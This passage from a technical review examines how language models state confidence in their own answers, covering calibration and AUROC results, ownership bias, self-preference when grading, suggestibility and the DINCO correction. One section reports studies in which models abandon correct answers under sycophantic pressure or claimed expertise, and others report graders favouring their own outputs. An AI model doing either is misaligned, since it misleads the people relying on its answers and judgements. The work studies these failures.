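Dai and Wang tried cutting off the lower part of the scale, which models hardly use, by starting it at 20, 40 or 60 and ending at 100. Starting at 20 made no significant difference. Starting at 60 lowered the efficiency ratio of all six models, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.58 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models kept their ratings close to the top instead of spreading them over the shorter range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3% of the available range.

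The cut-offs probably contribute to this drop too. On a scale from 60 to 100, a rating of 95 becomes (95 − 60) / 40 = 0.875 after rescaling, so a reply that counted as high on the 0–100 scale now counts as low. Even so, the results give no evidence that removing the bottom of the scale helps.

Models still favored round numbers when the scale had unusual end points. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38 the share was still 58%, although only 7 of the 36 possible values are multiples of five. Between 9% and 21% of the ratings on this second scale were also clearly outside the permitted range. Even lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 reduced every model's efficiency ratio by about 0.02, so an unusual range seems to add errors without preventing ratings from clustering on round numbers.

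### Phrases and their numbers

Instead of a number, the model can pick a phrase from a list. To score the replies, a researcher then has to decide what probability each phrase stands for. Tian and colleagues took the values from a survey in which 123 people on social media said what such phrases meant to them. Xia and colleagues used values of the same kind for thirteen phrases, including:

| Phrase | Probability |
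|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 |
| Highly likely | 0.90 |
| Likely; Probably | 0.70 |
| About even | 0.50 |
| Probably not | 0.25 |
| Unlikely | 0.20 |
| Almost no chance | 0.02 |

Two pairs of phrases share a value, so the thirteen phrases give only eleven different ratings.

A model may use these phrases differently from the people in the survey. Tian and colleagues therefore tried a second mapping, which sets the value of each phrase to the share of answers that were right when the model used it on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4, this reduced the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.03 on science questions and from 0.24 to 0.08 on TruthfulQA. The second mapping works well if the user has labelled examples, but no mapping can separate a true sentence from a false one if the model called both "almost certain".

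Phrases have also worked to some extent on claims from long texts, as when Zhao and colleagues had claims rated one by one. But they didn't test a plain number under the same conditions, so their results can't show whether phrases worked better than a number would have.

A looser method lets the model hedge in its own words, as in "I believe Curie won the prize in 1903", and converts the hedge into a number afterwards. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to do the conversion. They collected 10,000 hedged answers from four large models and had five people rate the confidence of each from 0 to 100. The small model's mean squared error was 51, or a typical error of about 7 points. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job, had a mean squared error of 183, or about 14 points.

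These errors understate how differently people read hedges, because Tao and colleagues discarded ratings far from the average for their confidence level and then kept only the answers that still had at least three ratings. The first step left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, and the second left about 1,600 of 10,000 answers. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%. A number avoids this problem, at least for the reader, who knows what figure the model wrote.

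### How much the wording changes the rating

If a rating expressed a fixed degree of belief, it should not depend on whether the prompt asks for a "probability" or for "certainty". Xia and colleagues tested this with seven ways of asking for a rating. Three asked for a probability on different scales (0 to 1, 0% to 100%, and 0 to 10), two replaced the word "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two asked for one of the thirteen phrases, either directly or as a lettered option. They measured stability as

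stability = 1 − average standard deviation of the ratings that one answer gets from different prompts

with all ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average stability over four sets of questions was 0.913. When the researchers instead varied the instruction for answering the question, kept the rating prompt the same and compared only answers with the same meaning, it was 0.986.

A stability of 0.913 means that the ratings of one answer had a standard deviation of 0.087 on average, or nearly 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Most ratings fall between 80 and 100, so changing the wording can move an answer's rating across much of the range that models use. The average would also be about the same if the ratings of 17% of the answers flipped between 0 and 1 from prompt to prompt and the rest never changed. Such flips do occur. For example, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave the same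 answer to a question about the element with the symbol Ti under ten different answering instructions, and rated it 1 five times and 0 five times.

The choice of key word mattered less than the choice between numbers and phrases. Ratings from prompts with different scales or key words tended to agree more closely with one another than with those from the phrase prompts. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with the lettered list. These results don't show which word is best, because the measure doesn't take into account whether the answers are correct. A difference in scale also slightly confounds the comparison of words. The "certainty" prompt, as printed, uses a scale from 0 to 10, while the "confidence" prompt uses one from 0 to 1.

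A model that rated every answer 95 would get a perfect stability score of 1, so Xia and colleagues also checked whether the rating changes when the model gives an answer with a different meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and compared the ratings of the most common answer with those of the least common one. On average, stated confidence differed by only 0.06 more between the two than among versions of the same answer. For P(True), the figure was 0.23. The AUROC of the stated ratings was between 0.60 and 0.66 on the four sets of questions. Much of their stability under new answering instructions therefore seems to come from how little they change with the answer.

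It is best to settle the prompt's wording before choosing a threshold. A rule such as "flag every sentence rated below 8" may flag a very different number of sentences after a small edit to the prompt.

### Reasoning before the rating

A model can also work through the problem before it gives a number, but the first experiments with this were disappointing. Tian and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning did not improve the calibration of stated probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found that it lowered GPT-3.5's average calibration error on five tasks from 0.41 to 0.25, but the average AUROC stayed at 0.56.

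On the school maths problems, for example, reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28% to 80%, while its ratings stayed between 80 and 100. The calibration error fell from 0.66 to 0.10 because accuracy had risen close to the ratings. But the AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55, so the ratings had become worse at distinguishing the remaining errors from correct answers.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, got a better result with DeepSeek-R1-32B, a model trained to reason at length. They asked it 270 questions and controlled how much it reasoned before giving an answer and a rating. If the model stopped too early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. With no reasoning, the AUROC was 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it rose to 0.80, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. The average rating stayed near 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong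 ones.

The 126 questions that required only recalling a fact are the most relevant to checking sentences. On these, 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy (from 51% to 53%) but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, so better answers can't explain the improvement. In the paper's example, a model asked for Charles Babbage's birthplace first names Cambridge, then mentions London as an alternative, and finally gives Cambridge a rating of 80%. A second model given only the reasoning could predict very similar ratings, which suggests that the rating largely summarises how many alternatives came up in the reasoning.

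Podolak and Verma's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the model has no hidden store of confidence that it can read out. The AUROC on factual questions was above chance even without reasoning, and forcing a reasoning model to skip its reasoning puts it in an unfamiliar situation. The study also covers only one model and few questions.

Other results partly support the practical advice. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5 expressed its confidence better, both in numbers and in hedges, when it used about 1,000 reasoning tokens per question than when it used none. Xia and colleagues compared models trained to reason with ordinary instruction-tuned ones, using prompts that demanded only the rating. On all four sets of questions, the reasoning models had a higher AUROC, by 0.03 to 0.09, but also a higher calibration error. They were also smaller than most of the other models,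 so training may not be the only cause of these differences.

In all these experiments, the model reasoned before it answered and could still change its answer. When it checks a finished sentence, the text is fixed, so it can express doubt only in the rating. The gain on factual questions suggests that reasoning first could improve these ratings too, but no experiment described here tested this on finished sentences. In the study by Podolak and Verma, a reply took about 15 tokens without reasoning and 223 with it. At those lengths, rating the thirteen claims in the Danny Faure biography would take about 200 tokens without reasoning and 2,900 with it.

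### Figures for frontier models

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that many models get wrong, is a hard test for stated confidence. Tao and colleagues asked models for a rating from 0 to 100, and in a separate run told them to hedge when uncertain:

| Model | ECE, number | AUROC, number | ECE, hedges | AUROC, hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
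| GPT-5-nano | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Results differ widely between models, and the biggest model in a family does not always do best. GPT-5's numbers separated right from wrong answers less well than those of its two smaller versions. Claude Sonnet 4's numbers did no better than chance, while its hedges were among the best results in the study. Refusals may explain part of that contrast. The calibration error excludes them, but the AUROC counts an answer such as "I don't know" as a confidence of 0, so declining to answer questions it would get wrong raises a model's AUROC.

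Other studies found much lower calibration errors in newer models. Dai and Wang report 0.08 for GPT-5.2, and Kale measured 0.19 for GPT-5.4 on factual questions. These figures do not show that calibration has improved since GPT-5, because the studies used different questions and the error depends heavily on how many a model gets right. GPT-5-mini gets only about 20% right on SimpleQA, while GPT-5.2 averaged 81% on Dai and Wang's tasks.

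The AUROC depends less on the share of right answers. Kale's AUROC figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on factual questions are both below the 0.72 that GPT-5 reached on SimpleQA.

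## What moves a self-rating besides truth: wording and authorship

Self-judgement assumes that a rating varies with the truth of the sentence. A pooled AUROC above 0.5 can't confirm this, since the model may only be rating easy subjects above hard ones. A better test changes one thing at a time. The rating should rise when a researcher replaces a false answer with a true one, and stay the same when the researcher changes something that doesn't affect whether the answer is true.

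Besides truth itself, three things could move a rating:

- **Authorship** is whom the prompt presents as the writer.
- **Familiarity** is how closely the text resembles what the model would write.
- **Belief** is whether the model takes the claim for true, as when it gives the same answer to a direct question.

A prompt can attribute the claim that Marie Curie's 1903 Nobel Prize was in chemistry to the model or to a student, which changes its authorship. Calling her "Maria Skłodowska" makes the claim less familiar without changing its content. A model that has mixed up her two prizes believes the claim in every version. Self-judgement is supposed to measure belief, but a model usually believes its own sentences and finds their wording familiar, so ordinary ratings can't show whether belief, familiarity or authorship is affecting them.

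The confidence experiments in this section used short answers, not sentences from long texts. The research on grading mostly concerns whole responses.

### Answers supplied by researchers

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) is mainly about token probability, but it also tests what affects a model's stated confidence. The researchers used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The researchers then wrote the start of the model's reply, with "Guess:", an answer they chose and "Probability:", so that the model added only the number. The prompt named no other author, so every answer appeared to be the model's own guess. When the researchers inserted the answer the model had actually given, 97% of the ratings stayed the same.

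| First answer | Second answer | Pairs | Average lead of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, reference spelling | Correct, another accepted form | 5,000 | 0.114 |
| Correct | Another model's wrong answer | 12,540 | 0.056 |
| The model's own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | 9,359 | 0.044 |
| Correct | The model's own wrong answer | 9,359 | −0.008 |

Both answers in the first row are correct. The trivia dataset lists several accepted forms of each answer, and Kim and Kang compared the reference form with the first alternative. In about a quarter of the pairs the two forms were identical, and their ratings hardly differed. In the rest, the reference form was rated 0.152 higher. Models also tend to write the reference form, which matched their own correct answers in 77% of cases, against 18% for the alternative, so familiarity is a likely cause of the higher ratings. But a model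 may also fail to link an obscure name to the right person, and its lower rating would then reflect a judgement that the answer is wrong.

The second row compares a correct answer with a plausible wrong one. The correct answer got a higher rating in 32% of the pairs, the same rating in 46% and a lower one in 22%. Counting ties as half, the correct answer scored higher 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the same models rated their own answers to different questions, their average AUROC was 0.70. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the pairs came mostly from hard questions, but they suggest that much of the 0.70 reflects differences between questions.

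Spelling could outweigh truth. On the trivia questions, the correct answer scored 0.074 higher than the wrong one when written in its reference form, but 0.019 lower when written in the alternative form.

When Kim and Kang supplied the answer to an unrelated question, the average rating was 0.18, compared with 0.76 for a plausible wrong answer. The models could recognize an answer of the wrong kind but had trouble detecting plausible errors. Errors in a fluent biography, such as a wrong year or the wrong Nobel Prize, are usually plausible.

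The last two rows cover questions that the models had answered incorrectly. The models rated their own wrong answer above another model's wrong answer and about as high as the correct one. Authorship can't explain this, because the format presented every answer as the model's own guess. The remaining explanations are belief and familiarity. Belief seems more likely, because on questions the models got right, they rated their own wording only 0.005 above a differently worded reference answer. Kim and Kang also suggest that the models were agreeing with their own beliefs. If so, the rating measured belief, as intended, but the belief was false.

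### Ratings that hardly depend on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, asked whether a model's stated confidence depends on its answer at all. For each trivia question, they sampled up to 30 answers from the model and looked at the probabilities it gave to the possible ratings of each answer. They compared these distributions, P and Q, two at a time, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

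JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they don't overlap. For Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, most values were close to 0, with a long tail of larger ones. Ratings also differed little between correct and wrong answers.

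Seo and colleagues count two distributions as similar if their Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is at most 0.1, a generous threshold. Suppose a model gives the top rating of 9 a probability of 0.9 for one answer and 0.55 for another, with the rest on 0. The average rating falls from 8.1 to about 5, yet the JSD is only 0.08. The JSD also ignores how far apart the ratings are, so it would be at its maximum if the model put all its probability on 9 for one answer and on 8 for the other.

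In another of their tests, which doesn't depend on this threshold, they replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, and the models still gave mostly high ratings. The models might have behaved oddly just because such input is unusual, but a rating based on the answer should have dropped. The result also fits the small difference Xia and colleagues found between the ratings of a model's most and least common answers.

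Instructing the models to consider their answer helped little. Across three models, the AUROC on trivia rose from between 0.52 and 0.56 to between 0.53 and 0.60. Seo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question. Training minimised the sum

L = L_LM + max(0, 0.6 − JSD) + max(0, 1 − (μ₁ − μ₀)) + |1 − (μ₁ + μ₀)|

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average ratings, from 0 to 1, of the correct and the wrong answer. The first term preserves the model's ability to answer questions. The second pushes the two rating distributions apart, the third puts the correct answer on top, and the fourth makes the two averages add up to 1. Between 1,000 and 2,000 training examples were enough to raise the AUROC considerably, including on exam questions that were not part of the training:

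| Model | Trivia before | Trivia after | Exam before | Exam after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

After training, the ratings also fell when padding replaced the answer. But a competing method, which trains the ratings directly on a version of the Brier score, better separated correct from incorrect trivia answers for two of the three models. Ratings can therefore improve without explicitly training a model to use its answer.

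The choice of training pairs also matters. Seo and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly when it chose the most probable token at each step, so the "correct" answer in the training data was always one the model already favoured. This probably teaches the model to report its beliefs more faithfully, but gives it no practice in doubting a false answer that it favours.

Calibration sometimes worsened as separation improved. On a set of science questions that the models mostly answered correctly, Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.05 to 0.14. The error was low before training because the model's high ratings were close to its high accuracy.

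Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, replaced answers that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had given in an earlier turn. In their example, the model wrongly gives Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect". The researchers substituted the correct answer "politician", the equivalent "political leader", the plausible but wrong "priest" and the absurd "board game". They measured confidence as the model's average score for high ratings minus its average score for low ones, before converting scores to probabilities. Confidence fell about as much with the correct answer (8.5 points) and its equivalent (8.2) as with the plausible wrong answer (7.7) and the absurd one (8.7).

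This experiment used only questions on which substituting the correct answer had lowered the model's confidence. On other questions, the correct answer raised it. This selection explains the drop for "politician", but not the similar drops for the other three answers. On these questions, the model was confident in the particular answer it had given.

If the answer adds so little, a model might rate its confidence just as well without one. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed three models ten science questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, then collected the answers separately. Compared with asking for an answer and a confidence together, this lowered the average calibration error over nine groups of questions from 0.27 to 0.15 for Llama-3-70B, from 0.33 to 0.14 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.23 to 0.13 for GPT-4o.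 But the method gives one rating to all ten answers, so it can't show which of them are wrong.

### One answer, two positions in the chat

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, keeps the answer the same and varies its apparent author, which the experiments so far left unchanged. The answer appears either in the assistant turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The model then rates how likely the answer is to be right. The main experiment used multiple-choice exam questions and tested all four options in both positions, whether or not the model would have chosen them.

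Across six open models, answers in the assistant turn were rated an average of 15.8 percentage points higher with P(True), 18.1 points higher with percentages and 26.8 points higher with phrases. The difference varied greatly between models; with percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points respectively for the three methods. On school maths, TruthfulQA and exam questions without options, the average differences for the open models ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points.

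Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They point out that sycophancy would have the opposite effect, since a sycophantic model should rate the user's answer higher.

A model can be justified in rating its own answer higher, though. If it gets 70% of such questions right, its choice of option B is evidence for B. A model that treated the chat history as accurate should rate any option in the assistant turn at about 70%, so its ratings for the four options would total about 280%. The reported totals were between about 198% and 315% for the three methods. In this experiment the history was misleading, because at most one of the four options could have been the model's choice. In a real text, the model wrote every sentence, so this evidence raises all ratings alike and doesn't help separate true sentences from false ones.

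The proposed remedy is to present the model's text as the user's. For a finished biography, that means pasting the sentence into the user's message in a new conversation. Quoting it later in the same conversation may not be enough, since the original would still be visible in an assistant turn. The remedy can't be used when a model rates each sentence right after writing it, because the text and the ratings are then in the same turn.

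### Does the remedy improve more than the level?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the position of the answer as the only difference between their two prompts, but the published prompts for percentages and phrases also differ in wording. The model has to rate its confidence that "your answer" is correct when the answer is in the assistant turn, and that "the answer" is correct when it is in the user's message. Both changes make the text look less like the model's own, so the result is still evidence about authorship. But the effect of position can't be separated from the effect of wording, and a user who moves the text but keeps the word "your" may get a smaller effect.

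The gains in calibration are harder to interpret. These are the average decreases when the answer moved from the assistant turn to the user's message:

| Method | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| Percentages | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.195 |
| Phrases | 0.268 | 0.261 | 0.252 |

The models rated all four options, and three are always wrong, so the average rating should be 0.25. Dividing the reported totals by four gives averages of 0.50 to 0.79 in the assistant turn and 0.34 to 0.61 in the user's message. With ratings this high, almost anything that lowers them will improve calibration. A model that rated every option 0.6 would have an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.5. Rating every option 0.4 instead would lower its ECE to 0.15 but leave its AUROC unchanged.

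More generally, if the ratings are too high in every bin, the ECE is the average rating minus the share of true answers. Lowering the average rating then lowers the ECE by the same amount. In the table, the average rating and the ECE fall by almost the same amount for percentages and phrases.

The Brier score can be checked in a similar way. If ratings exceed the truth labels by b on average and all of them fall by d, the Brier score falls by

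2bd − d²

If each model's original ECE is used as an estimate of b, the formula predicts an average decrease of 0.19 for both percentages and phrases. The actual decrease for percentages was 0.195, about what a uniform reduction would produce. For phrases it was 0.252, so their ratings must have fallen more where they were most mistaken. Better separation could explain this, but so could cutting high ratings more than low ones without changing their order. The calculation doesn't work for P(True). Its ECE fell much less than its confidence, which means some of its ratings were too low.

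A model that always answered 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. With the answer in the user's message, the six models averaged 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases. Even with the remedy, only the phrases did better than the constant rating, and only slightly.

The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would measure how well the ratings separate right options from wrong ones. It does plot the ratings of both groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues generally see no clear distinction between them. However, a cluster of wrong options got ratings near 0 in the user's message but up to 60% in the assistant turn, so moving the answer to the user's message may expose some errors.

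The exam results also mix the option a model would have chosen with three it would have rejected, and the paper doesn't report the chosen option separately. A self-judgement concerns only the chosen answer, so the tests with one answer per question are closer to it. The average ECE on those tests fell by 0.06 to 0.18. This is better evidence that the remedy reduces overconfidence, but these results don't show its effect on separation either.

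Lower ratings can also make calibration worse. If 90% of the sentences in a text are true and a model rates them all 0.95, its ECE is 0.05. Lowering every rating by 0.18 would raise the ECE to 0.13. The remedy is easy to try, but checking whether it helps find false sentences requires comparing the AUROC of both versions on labelled sentences.

### Naming the author

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to changing the author alone. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then got another message, usually with advice from an invented second model, and could change its answer. In half of the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time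 when it was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, measured from token probabilities, but much less when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

The task was to choose between two options, not to rate a sentence. Still, the result suggests that naming the model as the author can be enough to raise its confidence, and some published rating prompts name it that way. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) puts the text in the user's message, in line with the remedy, but labels it "Your previous answer". According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), such labels can shift grading models' verdicts in either direction.

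A prompt can also assign the model a persona. Xu and colleagues told their three models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models stated higher confidence as the expert and lower confidence as the layman, although their accuracy stayed about the same. Demographic personas also had stereotyped effects. For example, the models expressed less confidence as a woman than as a person of another gender, and more as a middle-aged person than as a younger or older one. A developer who opens every prompt with "You are an expert fact-checker" may therefore raise the model's ratings without improving its accuracy.

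### Separating the three influences

The experiments differ in how well they separate authorship, familiarity and belief:

| Experiment | What changes | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kang: two forms of a correct answer | Wording | Familiarity, if the model recognises both forms |
| Kim and Kang: own or another model's wrong answer | Content and wording | Belief and familiarity together, without authorship |
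| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues: assistant turn or user's message | Apparent author and some prompt wording | Authorship |
| Kumaran and colleagues: answer attributed to the model or to another | Named author | Authorship |

The same problem arises when language models grade other models' work. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models recognise their own outputs and favour them, which is called self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues linked self-preference to the text's familiarity rather than to self-recognition. Graders in such studies often aren't told who wrote the text, so any effect of authorship depends on the model recognising its own writing.

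*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested both explanations, familiarity and recognition, on models that graded work against a list of criteria. It measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. If familiarity were the whole explanation, graders should show no self-preference among texts that are all highly predictable. In the most predictable quarter of the texts, self-preference (where 1 means none) was 1.03 on health questions but 1.48 on programming tasks, so familiarity can't fully explain the programming result. When graders identified a program as their own, the figure was 1.88. This fits the recognition theory, but the programs they recognised may have differed in other ways.

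Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words in the answers with synonyms made graders less likely to prefer their own. But when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly, the preference returned. Wording alone can't explain that. One possible explanation is that the graders agreed with the content of their own answers.

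Agreement could also make self-preference look stronger than it is, because a model that solved a problem incorrectly may prefer the same wrong solution whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recalculated self-preference with a baseline correction. On maths problems, the estimate fell from 46.6% to 8.3% for Qwen-2.5-32B and from 29.4% to 4.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, but it stayed above 18% for two smaller Qwen models.

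## Accepting whatever claim is shown

Every self-judgement prompt described so far contains the claim being judged. Reading the claim may make the model more confident in it, whoever appears to have written it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this effect suggestibility. In their example, a model with no information about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan gives 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, also gives 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

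A model can state high confidence in several incompatible answers to the same question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked GPT-4.1 how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia, and it answered two, though the correct answer is three. They then asked for its confidence in each whole number from one to ten, using a separate prompt for each. GPT-4.1 stated 100% confidence in eight of the numbers and 80% in the other two.

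### Suggestibility, false belief and flattery

A high rating for a false claim can also come from a sincere false belief. The ratings of rival claims help to tell the two apart, as these invented figures for Kang's birth year show:

| State of the model | "Born in 1980" | "Born in 1990" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely believes it was 1990 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Doesn't know, and rates accordingly | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
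| Doesn't know, and is suggestible | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Only the suggestible model has a total above 1, which no consistent set of beliefs about one birth year allows.

Sycophancy means agreeing with a claim because the user seems to hold it. A rating prompt usually presents the claim neutrally, but an assistant trained to please might still take it for the user's opinion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how much it matters that a claim comes from the user. The study used multiple-choice questions that two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) had answered correctly, and added a statement in favour of a wrong option. The models often switched to that option even when the prompt attributed the statement to someone other than the user. An apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup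 tool, changed their answers far more often than the user did. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference.

Sycophancy can't explain most of this. It may explain some, because the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. The experiment also differs from self-judgement, because its prompts asserted the wrong answer instead of asking whether it was true.

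Nor does suggestibility seem to be a general habit of saying yes. Braun found that models lean towards "no" on English yes-or-no questions.

### Is it irrational?

The two ratings of 60% look like a plain contradiction, but Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that they may not be strictly irrational. The model gave them in response to different prompts, and the appearance of a claim in a prompt is some evidence for it. In symbols, the ratings are

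P(born in 1980 | the prompt says 1980) and P(born in 1990 | the prompt says 1990)

and nothing requires these to add up to 1 or less. Suppose a model considers 50 birth years equally likely, and that people who ask about a year name the right one 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the model should then give 0.6 to whichever year it reads. *BASIL* (2025) makes a similar distinction in studying sycophancy, where it separates the shifts in belief that new information justifies from those that it doesn't.

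In self-judgement, however, the claim comes from the model itself, not from someone with outside knowledge. If the model was guessing among 50 equally likely years, the claim has a 2% chance of being true. To decide whether to trust it, a reader needs the confidence that the model's own knowledge supports, without the increase that comes from seeing the claim. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore treat the increase as a bias to remove, even if it is reasonable given the information the model has.

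### Totals on right and wrong answers

If a model is suggestible because it lacks the relevant knowledge, its ratings of rival answers should have a higher total on questions it gets wrong than on questions it gets right. The total would instead be lower on the questions it gets wrong if the model rated every answer low when it lacked that knowledge. If its errors came from strongly favouring a particular wrong answer, the totals would be similar on both kinds of question.

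Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this by having Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. They measured P(True) for each answer in a separate prompt and added the ten values, so the total could range from 0 to 10. The mean and median totals were both higher for questions the model had answered incorrectly. Some of those questions had totals close to 0, which suggests that P(True) reflected the model's lack of knowledge, but others had very high totals. Many correctly answered questions also had totals above 1, perhaps because the model had guessed well. They found the same difference for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA and for claims from biographies, so it isn't limited to short answers.

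The exam ratings in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* are inconsistent in the same way. Even with the answer in the user's message, the ratings of the four options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on the method.

None of these experiments measures suggestibility directly, because none records the model's confidence before it sees the claim. A model that overrates anything plausible would produce the same totals. The cause matters less for correcting the ratings, which only requires using the totals to work out how inflated they are.

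### Dividing by the total

The correction assumes that a stated confidence f is the model's latent confidence g, the one it would have without the bias, multiplied by a factor β:

f(c) = β × g(c)

It also assumes that β is about the same for a claim and its rivals, since the model relies on the same knowledge, or lack of it, to judge them all. If the claims exclude one another and cover every possibility, their latent confidences add up to 1. Adding up the stated confidences then gives the bias:

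Σ f(c) = β × Σ g(c) = β

The latent confidence in any one claim is therefore f(c) divided by the total. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to its own claim, 0.6 to one rival and 0.3 to another. The total is 1.5, so the latent confidence in its own claim is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4.

In practice the list of rivals is incomplete and may lack the answer the model favours. If the ratings were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, dividing by their total of 0.5 would unjustifiably double the confidence in the claim to 0.6. Wang and Stengel-Eskin never divide by less than 1, so the correction can only lower a rating or leave it unchanged, and this claim keeps its 0.3.

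The model itself generates the rivals, called distractors. For short answers, Wang and Stengel-Eskin use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step to find different likely answers efficiently. For a claim from a biography, they prompt the model to write a similar statement that is plausible but false, and use beam search to get several versions.

### Overlapping rivals

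Distractors often overlap. Asked what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case, Qwen3-8B answered "a gun", with a P(True) of 1.00. Its distractors included:

| Distractor | P(True) | Uniqueness weight | Contradiction weight | Added to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
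| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The two jars are nearly the same answer, so each counts about half. A gun can also be a secret weapon, so that distractor hardly counts. A small separate model calculates these weights by estimating whether one statement implies or contradicts another. The uniqueness weight is 1 divided by the sum of the probabilities that the statements in the set, including the distractor itself, imply the distractor. The contradiction weight is the average probability that the distractor and the original claim contradict each other, taken in both directions. The total is then

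β = max(1, f(claim) + Σ f(distractor) × uniqueness × contradiction)

For the cello case, β is 5.91 and the corrected confidence is 0.17. The reference answer is "a machine gun", so the method gave a very low score to an arguably correct answer, but it also showed that the model would accept almost anything.

On the trivia questions, leaving out the weights lowered the AUROC of the corrected ratings from 0.85 to 0.78 and raised their ECE from 0.17 to 0.36.

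The full method, DINCO ("distractor-normalized coherence"), averages the corrected rating, which reflects what a model accepts on reading, with sampling agreement, which reflects what it tends to write. The two can disagree. The answer Qwen3-8B rated highest was also the one it was most likely to write for only 592 of the 1,000 trivia questions.

### Results on biographies and short answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DINCO on claims from biographies of 183 people. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where the last column is the correlation between a biography's average score and its share of true claims:

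| Score | ECE | AUROC | Correlation by biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) alone | 0.433 | 0.625 | 0.07 |
| P(True) divided by the total | 0.191 | 0.681 | 0.44 |
| Sampling agreement alone | 0.162 | 0.771 | 0.47 |
| DINCO | 0.076 | 0.767 | 0.52 |

DINCO is much better calibrated than plain P(True) and much better at separating true claims from false ones. It has half the calibration error of sampling agreement alone, but separates true claims from false ones no better. An editor who wants to check the most doubtful claims first would therefore do as well with sampling agreement. DINCO is more useful when the probability itself matters, for instance when a system withholds every claim with less than an 80% chance of being true.

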